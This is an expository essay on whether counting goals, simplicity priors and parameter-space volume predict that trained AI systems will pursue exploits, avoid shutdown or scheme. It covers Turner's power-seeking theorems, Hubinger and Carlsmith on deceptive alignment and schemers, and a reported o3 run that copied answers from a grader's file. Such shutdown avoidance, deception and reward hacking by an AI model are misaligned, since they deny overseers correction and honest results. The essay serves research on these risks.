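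Suppose an agent can enter one of three states, which are shutdown, room X and room Y, and must stay there forever. The rewards are 5 for shutdown, 2 for X and 0 for Y, so shutting down is optimal. The same three numbers can be assigned to the states in six ways. In four of them, one of the rooms has the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal. The same is true for any three different numbers.

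Turner and colleagues call the set of relabelings of a reward function its *orbit*. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many relabelings strictly favor the first action as strictly favor the second. They show that avoiding shutdown beats shutting down in this sense whenever the agent maximizes its long-run average reward and could stay in some other state instead.

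The definition combines a claim about *every* orbit, which needs no measure, with a count inside each orbit, which does. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that "most" puts a counting measure on each orbit and that some relabelings may be likelier than others in practice. The agent with two rooms avoids shutdown under four of the six relabelings, regardless of how likely each one is. If we draw the reward of each state independently from the same continuous distribution, all relabelings are equally likely, and the agent avoids shutdown with probability 2/3. If its designers give shutdown the highest reward nine times out of ten, that probability is 1/10.

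The majority can be much larger than two-thirds. In Turner and colleagues' main example, the agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. They prove that at least half of each orbit favors avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, raises this lower bound to three-quarters, as we would expect if the highest reward is equally likely to land on any of the four states. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately in Pac-Man.

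These are counts of goals, whereas the exploit share is a proportion of behaviors under one fixed score. In CoastRunners, the points for hitting targets are one member of an orbit, and what an agent would do under the other members doesn't affect which behaviors score well. The count is relevant if we don't know what reward an agent will end up pursuing. Even then, it describes optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues note that trained policies in complex environments are rarely optimal.

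### Dreamland and the relabeled agent

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that these theorems give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. One of its objections replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave.

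In the example with two rooms, suppose Dreamland has $k$ states and the agent can stay in any of them. If all the rewards are different, the highest one is in Dreamland in $k/(k+2)$ of the relabelings. With one state, this is the original shutdown case, and a third of the relabelings favor entering. With eight states, 80% do, and with 98 states, 98% do. Adding harmless states reverses which action "most" reward functions favor, much as splitting one move into several variants changed the count of behaviors.

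Thorstad thinks either response to this is bad for the argument. If most agents really would enter Dreamland, designers could deal with the threat by building a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland's states as much the same and wouldn't enter just because there are many of them, it is hard to see why it would avoid shutdown just because there are many states outside it.

His other objection is that an agent acts on its own values, regardless of what relabelings of those values would favor. He asks us to imagine someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean the first person could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder, valued at −150 and −500, 18 of the 24 relabelings rank a crime highest, but the person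 is no more likely to commit one. To learn anything about how an agent will behave, we need to know which values its training could easily have produced, and Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training.

A defender of the theorems could reply that they are right about agents whose rewards have nothing to do with what the states are. Such an agent probably would enter Dreamland, which is not paradoxical. The defender could add that, as in the ten-move game, the minority outweighs the majority only if its members have more weight on average. If three-quarters of the relabelings favor avoiding shutdown, the rest would need more than three times the average weight of that majority.

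This reply defends the mathematics, but it doesn't support a prediction about trained agents. Training that responds to what shutdown means could easily favor some relabelings by a factor of three, or of a million. Dreamland also shows that a designer can change the required factor at will by adding states that may make no difference to what training produces. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training would reliably prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. That is also a claim about training, and he supports it with the analogy to human morality rather than with measurements.

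Turner doesn't defend the stronger reading either. He has since described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments, and he says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking.

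## Weighting behaviors by simplicity

Turner and colleagues' count gives equal weight to all relabelings of a goal, however long they take to describe. A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to goals or behaviors with shorter descriptions. The standard version goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 considered the probability that a computer prints a given string when it runs a random program.

### Programs from coin flips

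A very limited computer can illustrate the idea. It reads a tape of binary digits, or bits, and prints a behavior for the ten-move game, in which ten B's are the intended solution and any string that starts with AAA is an exploit. It follows three rules:

- If the first bit is 0, print ten A's.
- If the first two bits are 10, print ten B's.
- If the first two bits are 11, read ten more bits and print A for each 0 and B for each 1.

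Suppose we fill the tape by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Each program of $n$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-n}$. The one-bit program for ten A's has probability 1/2, the two-bit program for ten B's has 1/4, and each of the 1,024 twelve-bit programs has 1/4,096. These add up to 1, because no program is the beginning of another.

The weight of a behavior is the total probability of all the programs that print it. Two programs print ten B's, the short one and the one that spells out every move, so the weight of ten B's is 1/4 + 1/4,096. The exploits' total weight is 1/2 from the short program for ten A's plus 128/4,096 from the programs that spell out their moves. Exploits therefore make up 68% of the weight of high-scoring behaviors, compared with 99.2% when every string counts equally.

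The *universal prior* uses the same construction with a universal machine, which can imitate any other computer if its tape starts with the right instructions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the weight of a string $x$ as

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\text{length}(p)},$$

where $U(p)=x*$ means that the machine $U$ prints something starting with $x$ when it runs the program $p$. The sum covers only minimal programs, which would no longer print $x$ if we cut bits off the end. To apply the formula to a behavior, we list the situations in a fixed order and write down the action in each.

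The length of the shortest program for $x$ is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K(x)$. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that most strings have a complexity very close to their own length, so most behaviors have no program much shorter than the string that encodes them. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* cites a theorem that the total weight of all programs for a string is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one. $M(x)$ is therefore roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, and each extra bit of complexity roughly halves a behavior's weight.

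Unlike equal weights on functions, these weights allow a learner to generalize. If a sequence follows a rule with a $K$-bit program, the probabilities that the learner gives to wrong next symbols add up to at most $K\ln 2$ (about 69 for a 100-bit rule), even over an infinite sequence. But nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever print $x$.

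### Spare bits

We can also get simplicity weights by counting tapes. The small computer never reads more than twelve bits, and there are 4,096 tapes of that length. On 2,048 of them the first bit is 0, and the computer prints ten A's whatever the other eleven bits are. Another 1,024 start with 10 and give ten B's. The remaining 1,024 each give a different string. If every tape has the same weight, the exploit share is again 68%.

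*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the general argument. Let all programs of some large length $\ell$ have the same probability, $2^{-\ell}$. Anyone can pad a program of length $n$ to length $\ell$ in $2^{\ell-n}$ ways without changing what it does, so its padded versions have a total probability of

$$2^{\ell-n}\times 2^{-\ell}=2^{-n}.$$

A shorter program gets more weight because it leaves more bits that can take any value.

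*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* asks whether the explicit penalty on length is necessary. It proposes giving equal weight to all programs below a huge cutoff, such as $10^{90}$ bytes. A program of 1,000 bits has almost $2^{1000}$ versions of 2,000 bits that differ only in "dead code", which never runs, so simple predictions would still get more weight. One reply pointed out that a 2,000-bit program can have dead code too. The shorter program's advantage therefore stays at about $2^{1000}$ whether we get it from the penalty or from the padding, so padding explains the penalty rather than adding a second one.

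### Hubinger's line

This equivalence matters for Belrose and Pope's overfitting parody, which counts functions. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to the parody with an exercise in finding the mistake in the following argument. Suppose we have a finite set of points along a line and a universal prior over programs that could fit them. There is only one way to implement a line, but a program that memorizes the points can do anything elsewhere. There are therefore more ways to memorize, so memorization has more total weight, and we should expect a learner to memorize.

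Belrose and Pope would object to the inference that a behavior gets more weight if there are more ways to implement it. Hubinger accepts that inference but rejects the premise that there is only one way to implement a line. A huge number of programs implement a line, if only because we can keep adding comments and other unused code to the shortest one.

Some invented numbers show how the count comes out. Let the shortest program for the line take 100 bits. A memorizing program needs 50 bits of instructions, 200 bits to list the observed points and 300 bits for arbitrary values elsewhere. There are $2^{300}$ such programs, each with weight $2^{-550}$, so together they have

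$$2^{300}\times 2^{-550}=2^{-250}.$$

The line has a weight of at least $2^{-100}$, which is $2^{150}$ times the combined weight of the memorizing programs. The arbitrary bits don't change that combined weight, because each bit doubles the number of memorizing programs and halves the weight of each program. The line has more weight because it takes fewer bits to state than the list of observed points.

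Hubinger says the counting arguments he likes were always about parameterizations, meaning the programs or network weights that implement a function. He has used such arguments to support the worry about *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI pretends during training to share its designers' aims. Another commenter asked how this fits with a talk in which Hubinger said there was "only one saint", or one truly aligned model. Infinitely many settings of a network's weights can implement the same model, so a count of one makes sense for functions but not for parameterizations. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level. That is a fair excuse for a talk, but the comparison still requires an estimate of how many bits an honest model needs. He agrees that we don't understand the parameter space of neural networks well enough to count there.

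Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks that counting goals and weighting them by program length are two views of the same thing. Other possible goals, such as "aardvark" and "abacus", far outnumber "helpfulness", so a count favors ending up with one of them. Program length favors the same outcome, because the unfinished specification "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits are in memory can complete it.

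Byrnes is right about weights on bit strings, and his example works like the memorizing programs. The long list of goals has a large total weight because all its members share a short beginning, though no particular goal on it has to be simple. In a report on *schemers* (AIs that perform well in training as a means to goals of their own beyond it), Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a set of goals with the simplicity of a goal in the set. Counting the many possible goals and then adding a bonus because the set is simple would also be a mistake, since it would use the same spare bits twice.

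Spare bits add to the weight of exploits only if the score stays high however we fill them. Most random changes to a boat's steering program would make it lose the race. Byrnes avoids this problem by assuming a powerful AI that can plan ahead, since giving the right answers in training would help such an AI reach almost any goal. He grants that counting alone makes the ability to plan ahead unlikely, but says we already assume it when we talk about powerful AI.

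### Changing the language

Description lengths depend on the language. Suppose we swap two of the small computer's rules, so that 0 prints ten B's and 10 prints ten A's. The intended solution now has weight 1/2 + 1/4,096 and the exploits have 1/4 + 128/4,096, so the exploit share falls from 68% to 36%. Exploits are no longer the majority, although no behavior's shortest description has changed in length by more than one bit.

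The *invariance theorem* limits such differences between universal machines. For any two of them, $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

The constant $c$ is the length of a program that makes $U$ simulate $V$. $U$ can run any program for $V$ that follows this simulator on its tape, so the shortest program for an output on $U$ is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest one on $V$.

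The theorem doesn't require $c$ to be small. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's view that the choice of language will probably have to be arbitrary. He expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but it can matter a great deal for behaviors with short descriptions. If an exploit takes 150 bits in one language and the intended solution takes 180, another reasonable language could easily reverse their order.

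If neither machine needs more than $c$ bits to imitate the other, switching between them changes each behavior's weight by at most a factor of $2^c$. The exploits could gain that factor while the intended solutions lose it, so the exploit odds can change by a factor of up to $2^{2c}$. In the two small languages, no weight changes by more than a factor of 2, and the odds fall from 2.12 to 0.56, a factor of 3.8 out of a possible 4. If $c$ is 100, the limit is about $10^{60}$. Even then, the theorem implies that a 200-bit exploit outweighs an intended solution that needs a million bits, whichever of the two machines we use.

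Some languages are clearly unreasonable. For any string, however complex, there is a universal machine that gives it a complexity of 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* acknowledges this but dismisses such machines as pathological. It suggests calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, and admits that nobody has agreed on a reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this definition only moves the choice to the reference machine.

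For prediction, a poor choice of machine adds only a finite number of errors, although *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the bound on errors for a particular sequence can be arbitrarily large. The consequences are worse for a system that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to choose actions, and describes unlucky choices of machine that make it misbehave drastically.

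### Is the exploit or the intended solution simpler?

Even in a fixed language, whether a simplicity weighting favors exploits depends on the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes exploits of a flawed score from exploits of bugs in the environment, and says the boundary is fuzzy. Exploits of a flawed score can be very short, because they often skip something the designer wanted. In CoastRunners, for example, the boat needs little more than a rule for turning in a circle. An exploit of a bug may have to specify an exact trigger, which would make it longer.

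Two changes to the ten-move game illustrate this. In the first, the loop opens only after the irregular sequence ABBABAA, and ten B's is still the intended solution. Eight strings then exploit the loop, and none has a short program. In the second, AAA still opens the loop, but the intended route is irregular, such as ABBABAABBA.

| Game | Equal weight on strings | Language with the shortest program for ten A's | Language with the shortest program for ten B's |
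|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2% | 68% | 36% |
| Irregular trigger for the loop | 89% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Irregular intended route | 99.2% | 99.95% | 99.91% |

Each entry is the exploits' share of the total weight. Both languages give more weight to the intended solution when the exploit is irregular, and more to the exploits when the intended solution is irregular. They give different results only for the original game, where the intended solution and the exploits both have short programs.

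In the gridworld boat race, lapping and shuttling are close enough in simplicity that the choice of language can decide which is simpler. If the language has words for clockwise and counterclockwise, a lap is "always clockwise", which is shorter than the alternating instructions for shuttling. If it only has words for up, down, left and right, shuttling can be "right, left, repeat", while a lap needs two moves in each of the four directions.

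The intended solution often follows the natural pattern in the data. A program could pass the 992 training problems in Caballero and colleagues' addition task by storing the answers. There are 19,999 possible sums, so each answer takes about 14 bits, and all 992 take about 14,000 bits. A program that adds is much shorter. If the test had only three sums, the stored answers would take about 43 bits, and storing them could well be simpler than adding.

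Other intended solutions depend on complex human concepts such as honesty. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters such a concept takes up in a network with a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of the network represents concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 of them, then each takes up a million parameters or fewer on average. A schemer would need the concept anyway to get through its training, so the relevant figure is the number of extra parameters needed to use it as a goal. A network with $2^{50}$ concepts could label each one with 50 bits. Carlsmith counts one parameter per bit, so using the concept as a goal takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the network. He concludes that schemers probably do have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

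A fifty-bit difference in description length is tiny compared with the size of a network, but under the universal prior it changes the odds by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. If training favored short descriptions as strongly as that prior does, this difference could determine the exploit share. But Kolmogorov expected description lengths to differ by hundreds of bits between reasonable languages, so using another language could reverse the ranking.

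Carlsmith also points out that if training very strongly favored simple goals, and the simplest long-term goal were maximizing hydrogen, the result might be an AI that wants hydrogen even if it was trained only to get gold coins. He doubts this would happen, partly because he expects the path training takes to matter.

### Priors that penalize computation

The universal prior ignores running time, so a short program that runs for a billion years gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes at once. *Speed priors* give low weight to strings that take a long time to compute. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that one such prior can still learn to predict any source whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data). This prior is computable, unlike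 the universal prior, but far too slow to use.

*Circuit priors* give more weight to functions that small circuits of logic gates can compute. A program can repeat an instruction a million times with almost no added length, while a circuit without loops needs new gates for each repetition. Circuit size therefore reflects the amount of computation as well as the length of the description.

A penalty on computation favors exploits that skip work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must extract certain IDs from a 50 MB log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of the number of calls, the honest solution's penalty is two bits larger, which reduces its weight relative to the exploit by a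 factor of 4. Copying a file probably takes less code than searching a log, so a penalty on description length favors the exploit too.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) claims more broadly that features such as excessive length and deferential formatting are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning. Some exploits are harder to produce than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once hacking had begun, the rate of the shortcut behavior rose by at least 40% over 100 training steps in all but one run. In that run, the shortcut required tightly structured text, which the paper suggests its small model had trouble generating.

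Deception may also take extra computation, since, as Byrnes notes, a deceptive AI has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. A preference for faster algorithms would therefore count against deception, though perhaps only infinitesimally. Hubinger once thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment, but no longer does.

A co-author of the parody replied that none of these priors apply to deep learning. Training adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time stay fixed, so it doesn't choose between long and short programs or between fast and slow ones. Hubinger said the formalism is easy to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size, and the co-author asked him for an example.

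In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) mathematically relate program length to a space of parameters. For any statistical model that meets certain computability conditions, they construct a machine that keeps printing data from the model while it gradually narrows down a random choice of parameters. The probability that it prints a given set of data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability the model gives those data, averaged over its whole parameter space. A universal machine can imitate this one, so the universal prior gives the data at least a fixed fraction of that average. This is only a lower bound, because the universal prior also includes every other computable model. A behavior with a short program therefore need not occupy much of a particular network's parameter space.

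## Weighting behaviors by their share of a network's parameter space

Most systems trained on a score are neural networks, and we can measure how much of a network's parameter space a behavior takes up. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly connection strengths between artificial neurons. Before training, a program draws them at random, usually from a bell curve or evenly from an interval. This *initialization distribution* also gives every behavior a weight, which is the chance that a network with parameters drawn this way has it.

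### From parameters to behaviors

The *parameter–function map* takes each setting $\theta$ of the parameters to the function $f_\theta$ that the network then computes. If $p(\theta)$ is the density of the initialization distribution, the weight of a function $f$ is

$$\mu(f)=\int \mathbf{1}[f_\theta=f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

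We can build networks for the ten-move game that reproduce three of its weightings. The first network has one parameter $v_t$ for each move $t$, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it plays B at move $t$ if $v_t>0$. This makes all 1,024 strings equally likely, so the exploit share is 99.2%.

If we now add a parameter $b$, drawn in the same way, that affects every move, the network plays B whenever $b+v_t>0$. For any given $b$, each move has the same chance of being B, and across random draws of $b$ this chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is the uniform weighting on $p$, and the exploit share falls to 73%. If we remove the separate $v_t$ and keep only $b$, the network can play only ten A's or ten B's, and the share is 50%. In all of these cases, the network's design and initialization determine the weighting over strings, so nobody has to choose one.

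In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the map from parameters to functions for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, possible functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, enough to compute almost all of these functions. The researchers sampled its parameters at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function came up.

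The frequencies closely followed a simple law, in which the function of rank $r$ has probability $1/(r\ln 2^{128})$. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, compared with $3\times10^{-39}$ under equal counting. If the law holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and about half the total weight falls on the most common functions, which make up only one in every 18 billion billion. Most of that range is extrapolated, because 10 billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in 10 billion. All of the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of outputs considerably.

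Simple functions get more weight partly because they leave more parameters free, much as short programs leave more spare bits. If ten neurons per layer are enough to compute a function, a network with 1,000 per layer can use ten and ignore the rest. Roughly speaking, this constrains only the parameters that feed into those ten neurons, about 1% of the total, while the others can take almost any value. A function that needs 500 neurons per layer constrains about half of the parameters.

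Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this idea into a theorem. Take a network of width $W$ and depth $D$, and draw its parameters uniformly from all the settings within some bound that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the true function, then with high probability the large network's error rate on new examples is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

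apart from logarithmic factors. A random fit therefore generalizes once there is enough data, without any help from the training method. But the guarantee concerns whatever function supplied the labels. If the labels come from a faulty score, the theorem says that a random fit will learn to reproduce the faulty score.

### When the bias offsets the count

Even when each simple function has much more weight than each complex one, simple functions can have little weight in total because there are far more complex functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied this balance in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), using the same kind of seven-input function. They chose a type of neuron that let them weaken the bias toward simplicity by drawing the initial parameters from a wider bell curve.

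The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. With the narrowest curve (a standard deviation of 1), the average weight of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The total weight at each level of complexity is the product of these two quantities, so it stayed roughly constant, and a random network was about as likely to compute a function at one level as at another.

With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions still had about $10^{25}$ times the average weight, but complex functions held most of the total weight. The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. When the target function was simple, the second network made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs, although both networks fitted the training data perfectly.

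Exploit odds can be just as sensitive to the strength of a network's bias toward simple functions. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ exploits, each 20 bits more complex than the only intended solution. If each extra bit halves a function's weight, the odds are $2^{20}\times2^{-20}=1$ and the exploit share is 50%. If it takes 1.25 extra bits to halve the weight, the odds are $2^{20}\times2^{-16}=16$ and the share is 94%. The network favors simple functions in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't determine the exploit share.

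### Does training follow volume?

Random draws are a guide to training only if training tends to find the solutions that take up the most room. This is the *volume hypothesis*. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, state several versions. (Belrose is also a co-author of the overfitting parody.) The strong version says that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, which means that the chance of ending at $\theta$ is proportional to

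$$p(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)},$$

where $L$ is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Among solutions with equal loss, only volume under the initialization distribution would then matter. Valle Pérez and colleagues made a similar assumption, that SGD samples the settings with no training error close to uniformly.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. To illustrate their objection, suppose two parameters sit at the bottom of a valley with curvature 1 in one direction and 10 in the other, and both start with a spread of 1. After half a unit of training time, plain gradient descent has shrunk the spreads to $e^{-0.5}=0.61$ and $e^{-5}=0.007$. The posterior would have spreads of 0.71 and 0.30, so training narrows the steep direction far more than the posterior does.

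Their weaker version compares only whole *basins*, regions of parameter space from which training flows down to the same low-loss area. The probability of ending up in a basin's low-loss area would be proportional to the basin's volume under the initialization distribution, even if training runs end up unevenly distributed within the basin. That would be enough to estimate an exploit share if each basin contained only exploits or only intended solutions.

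*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared training with random sampling, function by function. In the main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers defined a function by its answers on 100 other images, so there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, possible functions.

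They trained the network a million times with SGD and recorded which function each run found. Sampling random parameters until they fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long, so they approximated this sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that behaves like an infinitely wide random network. Under both methods, 90% of the probability fell on the same few tens of functions. The two methods typically gave each of these functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the approximated random sampling.

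The weights must be extremely uneven for this to happen. Only about one function in $8\times10^{24}$ makes three mistakes or fewer on the 100 images, while more than half make between 47 and 53. The accurate functions hold a majority of the probability only if their average weight is about $8\times10^{24}$ times that of the others. Mingard and colleagues confirmed for the Gaussian process that weight falls roughly exponentially with the number of mistakes. For SGD, they could compare only functions common enough to turn up in the runs.

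Other researchers have sampled real networks. Chiang and colleagues (2022), who named the volume hypothesis, used "guess and check", which draws random parameters until a network fits the training data. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the method with up to 32 training examples and found that SGD generalized better. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialized the networks and normalized the loss.

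Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the answer depends on the amount of data. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each restricted to +1 or −1, and up to 600 training images. Guess and check would not have worked at that size, so they ran a random walk that flipped a few parameters at a time and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. The amount of steering needed to even out the visits shows how many parameter settings have each combination.

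The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network, where guessing would get 10%. "Random fit" is the most common accuracy among all settings that classify every training image correctly.

| Training images | Digits, random fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
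| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 images, gradient descent finds solutions that are much better than the typical random fit. With 600, its lead is less than half as large on both collections. The trend is uneven, though. A deeper network's lead on the digits grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, while volume matters more as data accumulate. Their networks are small and have unusual parameters, so it's hard to say which would matter more in a large modern network.

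### The volume around one trained network

Random sampling can't measure the volume of a behavior that almost never comes up. Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network instead and measure how far its parameters can move before its behavior changes noticeably. They choose random directions in parameter space. In each one, they look for the distance at which the network's output probabilities differ from the original ones by an average of 0.01 nats, a small amount on a standard scale for comparing probability distributions. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region, weighted by the initialization distribution, and call the result the network's *local volume*.

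For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, the result is a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{10^{\,3.6\times10^{8}}}.$$

That is 1 divided by a number with 360 million zeros. It covers only the region reachable in straight lines from one particular setting of the parameters, so it isn't the behavior's total weight. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the behavior unchanged but usually moves the network to a different part of parameter space.

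The estimate may also be far off. In 31 million dimensions, volume grows as the 31-millionth power of distance, so a direction in which the boundary is 1% further away contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much volume. Nearly all of the volume can lie along a few long directions that a random sample misses, and the simplest version of the estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by using data from the training algorithm to sample more often in directions where the loss is flat, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimate is to the true volume.

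They also compared a normal image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to a poisoned one, trained to do badly on some held-out images. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training but the smaller one by the end, in line with the other measurements of poisoned networks. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the images used for poisoning also diverged sharply from the loss on the validation images.

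This supports the idea that solutions which generalize badly take up less of parameter space, though Scherlis and Belrose say that confirming any specific version of the volume hypothesis needs more research. Like the overfitting parody, it isn't evidence about exploits, which can keep scoring well on new examples. To compare exploits with intended solutions, someone would have to train one of each to the same score and measure the volume of both.

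### Random policies on scored tasks

*Random weight guessing* applies guess and check to tasks with a score. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tried it on five standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). They used three small network designs, the largest with two layers of four neurons each. For each design and task, they drew the weights of 10,000 networks from a bell curve and ran each network for 20 episodes without training.

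| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best average score, no hidden layer | Best average score, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −76.0 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 | −635.3 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | −123.3 |
| MountainCar, continuous controls | 90 | 0.0 | 96.1 |

More than 3% of the simplest networks solved CartPole, so random guessing would take about 33 tries or fewer on average to find one that does. No network of any design solved Acrobot, Pendulum or the standard MountainCar.

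Oller and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by the probability that a random network does acceptably well. This is the denominator of the exploit share, $\mu(\text{score}\ge\tau)$. To get the numerator, someone would have to watch the high-scoring networks and label each one as an exploit or an intended solution. In CartPole, a network might keep the pole up while the cart drifts toward the end of the track. It could get the maximum score if the episode ended before the cart ran out of room, but a designer who wanted the pole balanced indefinitely would call that an exploit.

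The labeling would not take long, because three percent of 10,000 is only 300 networks. That is enough to estimate a share near 50% to within about 6 percentage points. If none of the 300 were exploits, we could be fairly confident that the share was below about 1%. Oller and colleagues recorded only the scores, and no published study seems to label random policies this way. The three unsolved tasks have no networks to label, so an estimate for them would need many more draws or a lower threshold.

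We can calculate the exploit share by hand for the gridworld boat race. Suppose a policy picks clockwise or counterclockwise for each of the eight squares, and the boat starts in a corner and moves 20 times. Of the 256 policies, 86 get the top score of 10. One of them laps the ring, and the other 85 end up shuttling between a corner and an arrow square. If the network has a separate random parameter for each square, all the policies are equally likely and the exploit share is 85/86, or 98.8%. If we add a parameter that affects every square, as in the second network for the ten-move game, the lapping policy has weight 1/9 and the shuttling policies together have about 0.254, so the exploit share falls to 70%.

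Random initial parameters are less relevant to language models, which have already learned from a large amount of text before anyone trains them on a score. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured the space around such models by adding small random changes to all their parameters at once. If $s(\theta)$ is the original model's score, they define the *solution density* as

$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big],$$

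the probability that a random change $\varepsilon$ raises the score by at least $m$. In a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size. This is again the weight of the high scorers, here with $\tau=s(\theta)+m$.

Gan and Isola also examined the gains and attribute them partly to better reasoning and partly to better formatting of the answers. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to labeling high scorers. If a model already reached the right answers and only its formatting improved, its score rose without any improvement in its mathematics, though some designers would be happy with that.

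Some of the gains may not come from special parameter settings. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the parameters unchanged and added random numbers to the scores the model uses to pick its next word. With the same kind of selection and voting among several versions, this method matched or outperformed changing the parameters on most reasoning tasks.

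A network can also score high by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search on school mathematics problems, which tried 300 random changes and kept the 20 that scored best. On average, only 20% of those kept still improved the model on new problems. Anyone labeling high scorers as exploits or intended solutions would therefore need to retest them first, to exclude networks that scored well by luck.

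### Simple policies in reinforcement learning

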